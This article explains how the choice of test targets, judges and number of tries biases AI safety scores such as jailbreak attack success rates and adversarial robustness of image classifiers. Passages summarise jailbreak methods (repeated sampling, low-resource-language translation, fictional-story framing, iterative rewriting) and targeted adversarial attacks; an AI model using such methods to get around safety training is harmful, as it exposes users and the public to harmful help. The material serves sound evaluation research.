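# Testing AI safety on one selected set of targets or on many: how the choice biases measured robustness

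## What a safety score measures and what a target split is

A safety benchmark is a set of tests that measures how often an AI system fails in a way its developers or users want to prevent. A tester runs the system on each test, a person or a program decides whether the result counts as a failure, and the score is the share of failures. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to rank models and attack methods. The score depends on both the model and which tests the benchmark includes. Sometimes the choice of tests matters so much that the same model looks very safe on one set and very unsafe on another.

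The target of a single test is whatever the test is aimed at. In a test of a language model, the target is a harmful request that the model should refuse, such as a request for help with fraud. An attacker may disguise the request to get past the model's safety training (this is called jailbreaking), but the target stays the same because the attacker still wants the same help.

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. An attacker alters a picture slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Some attackers accept any wrong class, but in a targeted attack the attacker wants a particular one, called the target. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) calls the altered picture a targeted adversarial example. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, so each picture has 999 possible targets. Resistance to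 some targets does not imply resistance to the others, which is why *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) has a separate entry for "targeted robustness", meaning resistance to specific labels only.

Some safety tests involve no attacker. A hospital may buy a classifier that looks for tumours in small patches of lymph-node tissue, and the hospital's slides may look different from the ones used to train it. The Camelyon17 test imitates this situation. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the training data are 302,436 patches from 30 slides at three hospitals. One test set holds 33,560 patches from the same slides, and another holds 85,054 patches from ten slides at a different hospital. Here a target is an example from the new domain, which is the different hospital.

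A target regime is a group of targets of the same kind, such as all requests about fraud, all requests in one language, or all images from one hospital. A target split is the particular set of targets on which someone computes a score. The target distribution is the whole population of targets that the score is meant to describe, with a weight for each. The literature has no agreed term for a target split, and the terms used include behaviour sets, subsets, target classes and test domains, depending on the field.

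### The attack success rate

The usual score for attacks is the attack success rate (ASR), which is the number of targets on which the judge finds a failure divided by the number of targets tried. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a failure occurred. A lower ASR means higher measured robustness. The usual score for the tissue classifier is accuracy, where a higher score means higher measured robustness, so its failure rate is 100% minus the accuracy.

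The name "attack success rate" (ASR) is a little misleading. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, an ASR is the fraction of goals that the attacker reaches, not the fraction of attacks that succeed. The attacker may get many tries at each goal, and the score depends heavily on how many. They re-examined an earlier comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, a language model from Meta, in which one attack scored 89% and the other 31%. The first had drawn 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge. The second had spent 500 steps refining its wording and then drawn a single response. If a request works only one time in a hundred, the chance that it works at least once in 392 draws is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The two percentages therefore don't show which attack is better.

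Repeating a request without changing it can greatly raise the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its responses highly random. On 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same model with one try per request, though with a different judge. The choice of judge can change the rate by a similar amount. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeated unchanged requests reached an apparent success rate of 100% when the check only looked for refusal phrases, and 50% when a language model graded the answers.

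### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR the way a medical statistician treats the survival rate in a trial. The statistician uses the rate observed in a few hundred patients to estimate a quantity in the wider population, called the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a jailbreaking test has an estimand only once someone has written down a threat model with three parts.

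The success criteria state exactly which responses count as undesirable. Formally, they are a function *s* that takes a response and a request and returns 1 or 0. The criteria must also be relevant to safety. A rule that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable is exact but has nothing to do with safety.

The goal distribution, written 𝒟, is the target distribution for this kind of test. It defines which harmful requests matter and how probable each one is.

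The conditions cover the attacker's constraints, resources and information, such as whether the attacker can prepare the attack on the model under test or must prepare it on a different one. Chouldechova and colleagues add a fourth part, a rule for turning many tries into one verdict per goal.

With one try per request, the estimand is then

α = Pr over *P* ~ 𝒟 of [ *s*(*L*(*P*); *P*) = 1 ].

In words: draw a request *P* at random from the goal distribution, give it to the system *L*, and α is the chance that the response meets the success criteria. What the benchmark actually delivers is

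ASR = (1/*n*) Σ *J*(*L*(*P*ᵢ); *P*ᵢ),

where *J* is the judge and *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the requests on the list. Two substitutions separate the formulas. The judge stands in for the success criteria, and its errors carry over into the score. The list stands in for the goal distribution.

The first formula is undefined without 𝒟, because there is nothing to draw from. If a model fails on 20 of the 200 requests in a benchmark, the 10% failure rate describes only those 200 requests. Generalizing beyond them requires knowing what population they were drawn from, which many benchmarks never specify.

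The gap misleads readers when they compare categories of harm. If a benchmark shows a higher rate for adult content than for hate speech, the model is not necessarily weaker on adult content, because nobody has matched the two lists of requests for difficulty. As Chouldechova and colleagues put it, one list may be a novice's test and the other a graduate's. If both lists reflect the harmful requests that real users send, the comparison does show which kind the system complies with more often in ordinary use, but still not that the system is more vulnerable to that kind in an absolute sense.

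In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that a harm rate describes the model together with the procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling. On this view, changing any of the last four changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

The same ambiguity affects accuracy scores outside safety testing. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), presents a statistical model that separates two readings of one score. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, calls them benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy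 has wider margins of error because the questions on the list are only some of those that could have been included. On a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy covers only similar questions, so if every item on a list concerns fraud, the wider margin of error does not account for how performance might differ on other topics.

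### Random splits and selected splits

A random split is a sample that the tester draws at random from the target distribution, with each target's probability on any draw equal to its weight. The failure rate on one such sample will usually differ from the population's, but the sample is unbiased, meaning that these errors average to zero over repeated samples. They also tend to shrink as the sample grows.

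A selected split is chosen in some other way, such as by topic, difficulty, convenience (the dataset already existed) or result (the requests broke an earlier model). The model may therefore fail at a different rate on the split than on the target distribution. A lower failure rate on the split overstates the model's robustness, and a higher one understates it. This systematic gap is selection bias, and adding more targets chosen the same way will not close it.

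Most benchmarks are selected splits, at least in part. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used 29 experts to review 445 language model benchmarks, not limited to safety. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items, and 7.0% used it exclusively. Another 12.3% took all their items from readily available datasets. As an example of what can go wrong, the review describes a mathematics benchmark that reuses questions from an exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so the score does not predict how well a model handles larger ones.

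Selection can also be deliberate and sensible. The tissue test in *WILDS* (2020) uses images from five hospitals, and its designers held out the fifth for the final test "because its patches were the most visually distinctive". This is a good way to test whether a classifier can handle a hospital whose images look unusual, but a poor way to estimate its accuracy at the next hospital that uses it.

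A random part of a dataset represents only that dataset, which may itself represent very little. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, found that random splits of language datasets give overly optimistic estimates of performance. Even splits that they made as unfavourable as possible often underestimated the error on freshly collected data of the same kind. They recommend using several independently collected test sets instead. In safety testing, if the makers of a list of harmful requests chose only blunt, obvious ones, a tester who randomly splits the list in half will have only blunt, obvious requests in both halves.

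### One model, four regimes

To see how a safety score depends on the split, suppose that a model receives four kinds of harmful request, A to D, and that its failure rate on each can be measured without error.

| Regime | Failure rate | Share of harmful requests in use | Contribution to the average in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 70% | 0.7 points |
| B | 4% | 20% | 0.8 points |
| C | 10% | 8% | 0.8 points |
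| D | 45% | 2% | 0.9 points |

A tester who tests only A reports 1%, while one who tests only D reports 45%. A benchmark with equally many requests from each regime gives (1 + 4 + 10 + 45) / 4 = 15%. Weighting the regimes by actual use gives 3.2%, the sum of the last column. All four scores are correct, even though they range from 1% to 45%.

The ranking of two models can also reverse. Suppose a second model fails on 5% of requests in every regime. It is worse than the first by the average in use, 5% against 3.2%, but much better with equal weights, 5% against 15%, and far better in regime D. Saying which model is more robust therefore requires specifying which targets count and how much.

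The weights can change. If regime D grows from 2% of harmful requests to 20%, all at the expense of A, the first model's average in use rises from 3.2% to about 11%, with no change to the model. Such a shift is plausible because people who want harmful help have a reason to move to the regimes where they get it.

The split need not have the same make-up as the distribution. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026), a statistics paper that uses AI evaluation as one of its applications, distinguishes the mixture of groups one wants to know about from the way one collected the data. A tester with 100 requests from each regime can report the four rates separately, then weight them 70/20/8/2 to estimate the average rate in use. This works only if the split contains all four regimes and the tester knows the weights.

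### Three questions a score may answer

The 3.2% measures *how often the system fails in use*. Estimating this requires a sample of real use, or weights taken from real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) objects that raw refusal rates treat every category of harm as equally common. It proposes multiplying each category's failure rate by how often such requests occur in real use, which is the calculation in the table's last column.

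Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, drew user messages uniformly from past ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They also had scores from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a split selected by result, since it consists of real prompts that had previously drawn misbehaviour from models. For GPT-5.4, 21.0% of the selected harassment prompts produced an unsafe reply, against 6.7% of those for sexual content. In use after release the order was reversed, with 63.4 harassing replies per 100,000 against 110.2 with disallowed sexual content. The selected prompts for non-violent wrongdoing produced no unsafe replies (0.0%), yet the failure occurred 11.4 times per 100,000 replies in use. The sizes of the two sets of rates are not comparable, because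 one covers only difficult prompts and the other covers all sorts of ordinary conversation. The reversed order is still a reason for caution about using results on the selected set to forecast failures in use.

An average in use also has limits. The ChatGPT sample left out business accounts, programmers' access and conversations with attached files, so it covered only part of actual use. Williams and colleagues note that a rare but disastrous failure, occurring once in 10 million conversations, will probably not turn up in a simulation of one million. The average also counts a failure in regime D the same as one in regime A, even if D concerns weapons and A concerns insults. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish between levels of severity.

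A selected split is the right tool for measuring how often a system fails against one named threat, provided that it samples requests for that threat fairly. For example, a bank that worries about fraud wants the failure rate for fraud. If fraud is regime A, that rate is 1%, which is a good answer to the bank's question. But if the 1% is reported without saying that it covers only fraud, readers may mistake it for the model's general failure rate. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the choice of split should depend on the purpose of the evaluation and that there is no one right choice. This seems correct as long as the purpose is reported with the number.

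The worst-regime rate, the highest failure rate among the regimes tested, measures how exposed a model is to an attacker who wants any failure at all. Such an attacker can try each regime and stay with the one that works best, so how ordinary users are distributed across the regimes doesn't matter. In the example, the worst-regime rate is 45%. It covers only the regimes tested. If the model fails on 80% of an untested regime E, the worst-regime rate is still 45%, but an attacker who finds E will succeed much more often.

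## How the choice of targets biases a score

A formula gives the exact gap between the failure rate on a split and the failure rate on the whole target distribution. Suppose the distribution consists of *N* equally weighted targets and the split contains *n* of them. (A target with three times the usual weight can count as three identical targets.) Suppose also, for now, that the attacker gets one try at each target and the judge makes no mistakes.

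Each target has two labels. *R* is 1 if the target is in the split and 0 otherwise. *F* is 1 if the model fails on the target and 0 otherwise. Over all *N* targets, the average of *R* is the selection rate, *f* = *n*/*N*, and the average of *F* is the true failure rate, α.

### The covariance identity

The failure rate on the split is the number of targets with both labels equal to 1, divided by *n*. Dividing both numbers by *N* turns this into the average of *R* × *F* divided by *f*. Subtracting α then gives

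split rate − α = avg(*RF*)/*f* − α = [avg(*RF*) − *f*α] / *f* = Cov(*R*, *F*) / *f*.

Cov stands for covariance, the average of a product minus the product of the averages. Here it is the share of targets that are in the split and that the model fails on, minus the share expected if selection were unrelated to failure. It is negative when the split contains too few of the model's failures, which overstates robustness, and positive when it contains too many.

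Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, uses this identity to study opinion polls and other large datasets that are not random samples. The identity only rearranges the definition of an average, so it requires no assumption about probability. It therefore also holds for random splits, where the covariance averages to zero over repeated draws.

If a model fails on 200 of 1,000 targets, α is 20%, and a random split of 100 targets would contain about 20 failures. But if each target the model fails on is half as likely to enter the split as each of the others, those 200 targets carry the weight of only 100, and the split shows a failure rate of 100/900, or 11.1%, on average. This could happen if the benchmark's makers mostly wrote down obvious requests, which are also the ones developers train models to refuse.

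The identity gives the same bias. About 11.1 of the 1,000 targets are both in the split and failed, so avg(*RF*) is 0.0111, and *f*α is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The covariance is 0.0111 − 0.02 = −0.0089, and dividing it by 0.1 gives −8.9 percentage points.

If failed targets have three times the usual chance of being selected, they count as 600 against 800, and the failure rate on the split is 600/1,400, or 42.9%. The same model looks almost four times as vulnerable as it did on the first split. A benchmark made up largely of requests that broke similar models could have this bias.

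If a failed target is *r* times as likely to be selected as any other target, and α is the failure rate across all targets, the expected failure rate on the split is *r*α / (*r*α + 1 − α).

### Why a larger split keeps the bias

The failure rate given by that last formula does not depend on the size of the split. When failed targets have half the usual chance of being selected, splits of 100, 400 and 900 targets all show a failure rate of 11.1% on average. The split of 900 contains all 800 targets that the model withstands and 100 of the 200 on which it fails.

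More targets do narrow the margin of error. The usual 95% interval around 11.1% runs from 4.9% to 17.3% for 100 targets, from 8.0% to 14.2% for 400, and from 9.1% to 13.2% for 900. None of these intervals contains the true 20%, and a larger split only makes the wrong estimate look more certain, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

To separate the quality of a sample from its size, Meng rewrites the identity as a product of three factors:

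split rate − α = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ.

The first factor, ρ, is the correlation between *R* and *F*, which Meng treats as the measure of data quality. The second depends only on the share of the population that the split covers. The third, σ, is the standard deviation of *F*, which equals √(α(1 − α)) when each target either fails or doesn't. In the example with 11.1%, σ is 0.4, the second factor is 3, and ρ is about −0.074.

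With 200 failures among 1,000 targets and a split of 100 targets, the lowest possible correlation is −0.167, which occurs when the split contains no failures. A correlation of −0.074 is therefore less negligible than it sounds. Meng warns that when both labels are yes-or-no, the possible range of ρ can be narrow, so its size is easy to misjudge.

Random sampling works because it keeps ρ tiny, typically about 1/√*N*, so ρ shrinks as the population grows. Other ways of choosing targets have no mechanism that shrinks ρ like this. Suppose the population is one million targets instead of 1,000, the split holds 100,000, and failed targets still have half the usual chance of being chosen. The bias is still −8.9 points. In the small population, this was 2.3 times the standard error of a random sample of the same size, but now it is 74 times. By Meng's formula for effective sample size, which compares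 mean squared errors, those 100,000 tests are no more accurate than a random sample of about 20.

Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. Data from a large election survey suggest a correlation of about −0.005 between being a Trump voter and reporting it. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

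The bias would be zero if a split covered every target, since the second factor is zero when *f* is 1. Full coverage may be possible with a fixed list of 1,000 wrong classes, but not with harmful requests, because people can word them in practically unlimited ways and any benchmark covers a negligible share.

A tester can't measure a split's bias from the split alone, because every target in it has *R* = 1 and there is no variation in *R* to correlate with failure. The tester needs results from outside the split, such as a small random sample of other targets or a record of failures after release. Meng could calculate ρ for the election because the votes were eventually counted. Without such results, a tester can still estimate the true failure rate under different assumptions about selection. If a split shows 11.1% and failed targets were between half as likely and twice as likely to be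 selected as the others, the true rate lies between 5.9% and 20%, before any allowance for sampling error. That range is more informative than the interval from 9.1% to 13.2%.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, demonstrate the problem with PRISM, a dataset in which people talked with language models and graded every response for satisfaction from 1 to 100. Because all the grades are known, the true averages are too. They repeatedly drew samples in which responses that the user had rejected were about twice as likely to be drawn as the others, then analysed each sample as if it were random. With 5% of the responses sampled, the correlation between selection and grade had a magnitude of only 0.029. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time.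 The selection was artificial and the grades measured satisfaction, not safety, but the same arithmetic applies to safety scores.

A popular remedy is to have a language model predict the grade of every response, then correct the predictions with the human grades. Kawano and colleagues point out that this doesn't help when the human grades come from a biased sample, because the correction is then biased too.

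A tester can correct for unequal selection if they know each target's chance of being selected. They weight each result by the inverse of that chance, a method called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. In the example, failed targets entered the split with probability 1/18 and the others with probability 1/9. Counting each failure 18 times and each success 9 times gives 200 failures and 800 successes, which is the true failure rate of 20%. No tester could set those probabilities in practice, because nobody knows in advance which targets a model will fail on. But a tester can choose to sample Zulu requests at ten times the rate of English ones, then give each Zulu result one-tenth the weight in the average. Kawano and colleagues recommend sampling with known probabilities for this reason. They contrast it with the common practice of grading conversations that reached a human because of a complaint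 or an automatic flag.

### When the bias cancels between two models and when it reverses them

People often care less about the exact failure rate than about which of two models is safer. It is tempting to think that a biased split is good enough for this, since both models take the same test. Applying the identity to models X and Y and subtracting gives

(gap on the split) − (true gap) = Cov(*R*, *F*ₓ − *F*ᵧ) / *f*.

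Targets on which both models fail, or both succeed, contribute nothing to *F*ₓ − *F*ᵧ. The comparison is unbiased if selection is unrelated to the difference between the models, even if selection is strongly related to target difficulty. For example, suppose X fails 10 percentage points more often than Y in every regime. A split with too many targets from a difficult regime raises both failure rates by the same amount, so the gap remains 10 points.

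The bias doesn't cancel when the models have different weaknesses. Suppose model X fails on 10% of targets in regime A and 30% in regime B, while model Y fails on 20% in A and 15% in B. If a share *b* of the targets come from B, X's failure rate is 10 + 20*b* percent and Y's is 20 − 5*b* percent. The rates are equal when *b* is 0.4.

| Share of targets from B | Model X fails on | Model Y fails on | More robust model |
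|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 20% | X |
| 20% | 14% | 19% | X |
| 40% | 18% | 18% | Equal |
| 50% | 20% | 17.5% | Y |
| 80% | 26% | 16% | Y |
| 100% | 30% | 15% | Y |

Suppose that 20% of the target distribution comes from B, but a benchmark splits its targets evenly between the two regimes because that seems fair. The benchmark understates X's robustness by 6 points and overstates Y's by 1.5. It therefore puts Y ahead by 2.5 points when X is actually ahead by 5. Adding more targets in the same proportions would only make the wrong order look more certain.

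If one model has the lower failure rate in every regime, changing the mix of regimes can't reverse the models' order. Publishing the rates by regime lets readers check whether this is the case. The check works only if the targets within each regime are a fair sample of that regime. For example, if the fraud targets are all blunt requests, the order could still reverse on other kinds of fraud request.

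Anyone who can adjust the split after seeing such numbers can also choose which model scores best. *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026) proposes a way to shrink benchmarks by leaving out prompts that resemble each other, and warns that a user of this method could try different settings until the remaining subset favours a particular model. The paper recommends that benchmark curators fix and publish all the settings before they evaluate any model.

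### Splits that agree with each other

Different splits of the data sometimes give nearly the same score. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) needed three separate sets of requests: one to tune a safety instruction for a language model, one to choose among the tuned versions and one for the final test. They started from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same subject. Because 100 pairs were too few to split three ways, they had another language model write 200 more.

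Dividing the 300 pairs at random produced splits whose attack success rates differed by up to 5.2 points, about as much as chance alone would produce. The failure rate over the whole pool was 14.5%, and at that rate the gap between two random splits of 100 has a standard deviation of up to about 5 points. The gap involves no selection bias, and larger splits would reduce it.

Dherin and colleagues balanced the splits to bring their scores closer together. They measured how often Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, failed on each request. It never failed on 223 of the 300 requests and failed at least half the time on 45. They then used a program to spread the difficult requests and the harm categories evenly over the three splits. The program proposed up to 50,000 swaps and rejected those that made the balance worse. When they ran the model again with its original safety instruction,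 the ASRs on the three splits were 15.2%, 15.6% and 13.8%.

Balancing the splits pushed the identity's covariance between selection and failure close to zero within the pool. The agreement is therefore largely a result of the balancing, because the same model's failures determined which requests went into each split. Another model may fail on different requests, so the splits may not be balanced for it. The agreement also doesn't show that the pool represents a wider population of harmful requests.

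Dherin and colleagues explain that their margins of error measure how much the score varies when the model answers the same requests again, not how much it would vary with other requests.

### Judge errors that look like differences between targets

Scores can also differ by tens of points when the targets are exactly the same. One reason is that the judge makes mistakes. Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of real failures that the judge counts as failures, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly counts as failures. If α is the true failure rate, then

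expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally safe systems can receive very different scores. In their example, both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the expected ASR is 46% for one and 60% for the other. These numbers imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable responses, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to compare the two systems. Error rates can also differ between real systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful response but rarely made this error with other models.

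False positives matter most when a model is robust. If a model fails on 1% of targets, and the judge flags 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of the other targets, the expected attack success rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.05 × 99%, or about 5.9%. Roughly five out of six reported failures are the judge's mistakes.

Judge error can look like a split effect when the judge is less accurate in some regimes than in others. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 10% in both English and Zulu. The judge catches 90% of failures in both languages, but wrongly flags 2% of acceptable English responses and 20% of acceptable Zulu ones. The measured attack success rate (ASR) will be about 11% on an English split and 27% on a Zulu split, and a reader would naturally but wrongly conclude that the model is less robust in Zulu.

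*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives an extreme example of how much the judge can affect a score. The paper translated 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, into four languages with little online text, and translated the models' responses back into English. Across three models, 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) counted as successful attacks when the judge only looked for refusal phrases. When a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were, the number fell to 4 of 150 (2.7%). For one of the models, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

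A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for α: α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). For the system with the 46% score, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, which is the correct value. The tester has to estimate the two error rates from human-labelled responses, separately for each model and regime being compared.

### How much the judge's instructions matter

When the judge is a language model, its verdicts also depend on the wording of its instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested this with HarmBench, a standard benchmark of 400 harmful requests. Six models answered each request once, and one judge model graded those same responses under 12 different instructions. The instructions told the judge to assess a response either claim by claim or as a whole, and either addressed the judge as an expert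 or used neutral language. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings, all with the same definition of harm.

The measured failure rate of DeepSeek V3, an open Chinese model, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 instructions, although the targets and responses stayed the same. Most of the difference came from wording alone, since the rate varied by as much as 20.1 points among three instructions with the same structure and kind of address. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points across all 12 instructions.

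The ranking of the models could also change with the instruction. Under one instruction, GLM-5 failed on 7.9% of requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 5.8%, while under another the rates were 15.0% and 16.8%. DeepSeek V3's rate was far enough above the others that it was the highest under every instruction. Zhang had no human labels for the responses, so could not tell which instruction was most accurate.

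These results also depend on the targets. Changing the instructions moved the failure rate for copyright requests by 39.6 points, but no other category moved by more than 5.4, and harassment did not move at all. Copyright accounts for 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests, perhaps because the benchmark's makers did not expect it to be so hard to judge. A benchmark without copyright requests would have made the judge look far more dependable.

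### One response or the best of many

Researchers should also hold the number of tries constant before attributing a difference to the targets. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison of 392 responses with a single response. The 392 came from drawing eight responses at each of 49 decoding settings, which control how randomly the model chooses words. The original study concluded that some settings made the model more vulnerable.

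Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models and drew 49 responses to each request at every randomness setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success among the 49 responses rose steadily with randomness.

The reason is how failures are spread over the targets. A model that always fails on 20% of requests and never on the rest has an ASR of 20% with either one try or 49. A model that fails with probability 20% on each try at any request also has an ASR of 20% with one try, but practically 100% with 49. Settings that added randomness made Llama 2 somewhat more like the second model, because more requests had at least a small chance of a successful attack. The one-try and 49-try scores estimate different quantities, and neither is biased.

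Changing the number of tries can also reverse a ranking of attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared two attacks on Vicuna, an open model, using the same 50 requests. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of them when it could draw up to 25 responses. An attack that wraps the request in a fictional story succeeded on 32% with only one response. When both could draw up to five, the rewriting attack succeeded on 16% and the story attack on 66%. The second test also cut the rewriting attack's separate searches from five to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

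Judge errors affect the score more when each target gets more tries, because a single false positive is enough to count the target as failed. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 acceptable responses. This may help explain why two judges gave success rates of 100% and 50% in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, where each request was sent unchanged 100 times. A third judge, a trained classifier, gave 80%, and one author estimated about 42% from an informal reading of the responses.

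## Easiest, average and hardest targets in attacks on image classifiers

Attacks on image classifiers avoid most of the problems with judges, because a program can check whether the classifier gave the altered picture the class that the attacker wanted. The possible targets can also all be listed, so a researcher can keep the classifier and the picture the same and change only the target. This isolates the effect of target choice better than a test with harmful requests can. Researchers did this as early as 2016 and found large differences between targets.

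### Three rules for choosing the wrong class

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, introduced three new attacks and tested them under three rules for choosing the target class:

- Average case: draw a wrong class at random.
- Best case: attack every wrong class and report the one that was easiest to reach.
- Worst case: attack every wrong class and report the one that was hardest to reach.

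The names reflect the attacker's point of view, so the "best case" is the one in which the classifier looks weakest. A reader who takes it as good news about the classifier would misread it. "Easiest", "random" and "hardest" are clearer names.

Carlini and Wagner mainly measured robustness by how much a picture had to change before the classifier assigned it to the target class. One of their measures squares the change in each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1), adds up the squares and takes the square root. A larger result means a more robust classifier. They also ran older attacks, including the fast gradient sign attack, which shifts all the pixels by the same amount in a single step. They tried steps of different sizes and recorded a failure if none produced the target class.

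The table shows results for three datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, and both have ten classes. Each result comes from 1,000 pictures.

| Measure | Dataset | Easiest class | Random class | Hardest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change needed, new attack | MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| | ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
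| Success rate, fast gradient sign | MNIST | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| | ImageNet | 100% | 2% | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, the fast gradient sign attack reached at least one of the nine wrong classes for 99% of the pictures, but all nine for only 1%. For 98% of the pictures, success therefore depended on which class the tester picked. A tester could use the same attack on the same classifier to support a claim of almost no robustness or almost perfect robustness.

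The new attack reached its target every time under all three rules, so the choice of target affected the size of the change it needed but not its success rate. On ImageNet, the hardest class required about seven times as much change as the easiest. Another of the new attacks, which altered as few pixels as possible, needed to change 48 of about 89,000 pixels for the easiest class, 410 for a random one and 5,200 for the hardest.

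The CIFAR-10 average for the easiest case can mislead because the classifier got about 20% of the pictures wrong before any attack, and those pictures need no change. If the average of 0.17 includes them as zeros, the average for the remaining pictures is about 0.21. The ImageNet test avoided this problem by using only pictures that the classifier got right.

The other problem arises when an attack sometimes fails, because the average change then covers only the successes. On MNIST, one weaker variant of the new attack succeeded 80% of the time for the easiest class, 44% for a random class and 18% for the hardest. Its average change also fell, from 4.55 to 3.22 to 2.93, probably because the attack failed in the cases that needed large changes. A reader who saw only those averages would wrongly conclude that the hardest classes need the smallest changes.

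Target choice also affects how useful a defence appears. Defensive distillation, a training method, had reportedly cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner still reached every target on classifiers trained this way. On MNIST, the defence increased the change an attack had to make to an image by about 25% for the easiest and random target classes, but only about 12% for the hardest. Although all of these gains are modest, a tester who used only the hardest classes would report about half the benefit.

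### What a sample of 100 classes can miss

Targeting all 999 wrong classes for every ImageNet picture takes a lot of computing time, so Carlini and Wagner approximated the easiest and hardest cases by drawing 100 classes at random. A sample like this gives a fair estimate of the average difficulty, but it will usually miss the easiest and hardest classes.

Suppose that one of the 999 wrong classes is unusually easy to reach. A random draw of 100 has a 100/999, or about 10%, chance of including it, so the tester misses it about 90% of the time. With five equally easy classes, the chance of missing all of them is still 59%, and with ten it is 35%. There would have to be about 28 such classes for the chance to fall to 5%.

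The error can also be expressed in ranks. Number the wrong classes from 1 (easiest) to *N* (hardest) and draw *n* of them at random. The expected rank of the easiest class in the draw is

(*N* + 1) / (*n* + 1) = 1,000 / 101 ≈ 9.9.

On average, then, the "easiest" class in the sample is about the tenth easiest overall, and the "hardest" is about the tenth hardest. The sample therefore overstates robustness in the easiest case and understates it in the hardest, even though every class had the same chance of selection. The covariance identity doesn't capture this error because it only concerns averages. The size of the error depends on the classifier. For example, the error in the easiest case is small if the ten easiest classes are about equally easy.

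It is unclear how far this affects the ImageNet figures above. The paper's ImageNet table has columns headed "Untargeted", "Average Case" and "Least Likely". An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, and the least likely class is presumably the one with the lowest score on the original picture. Neither requires drawing 100 classes. If the headings are right, the last column may not show the hardest class either, since the class with the lowest score need not be the hardest to reach.

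### Why AutoAttack tries nine classes

A tester who wants the easiest classes can do better than drawing at random by using the classifier's scores as a guide. The classifier scores every class and reports the one with the highest score. If a wrong class already has a high score, the attack has a smaller gap to close.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) used this hint in AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that became a standard test. Two of the four attacks separately target each of the nine wrong classes that the classifier scores highest on the original picture. On a dataset with ten classes, these nine are all the wrong classes. On ImageNet they are nine out of 999, a selected set that the designers chose to find the classifier's weaknesses.

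One reason for the rule was to limit computation. One of the two attacks, FAB, also has an untargeted version that must calculate at every step how each class's score responds to each pixel. The time and memory it needs grow with the number of classes, and Croce and Hein found it unworkable on datasets with 100 or 1,000 classes. If the attack instead aims at one class at a time and stops after nine, the time and memory it needs no longer depend on the number of classes.

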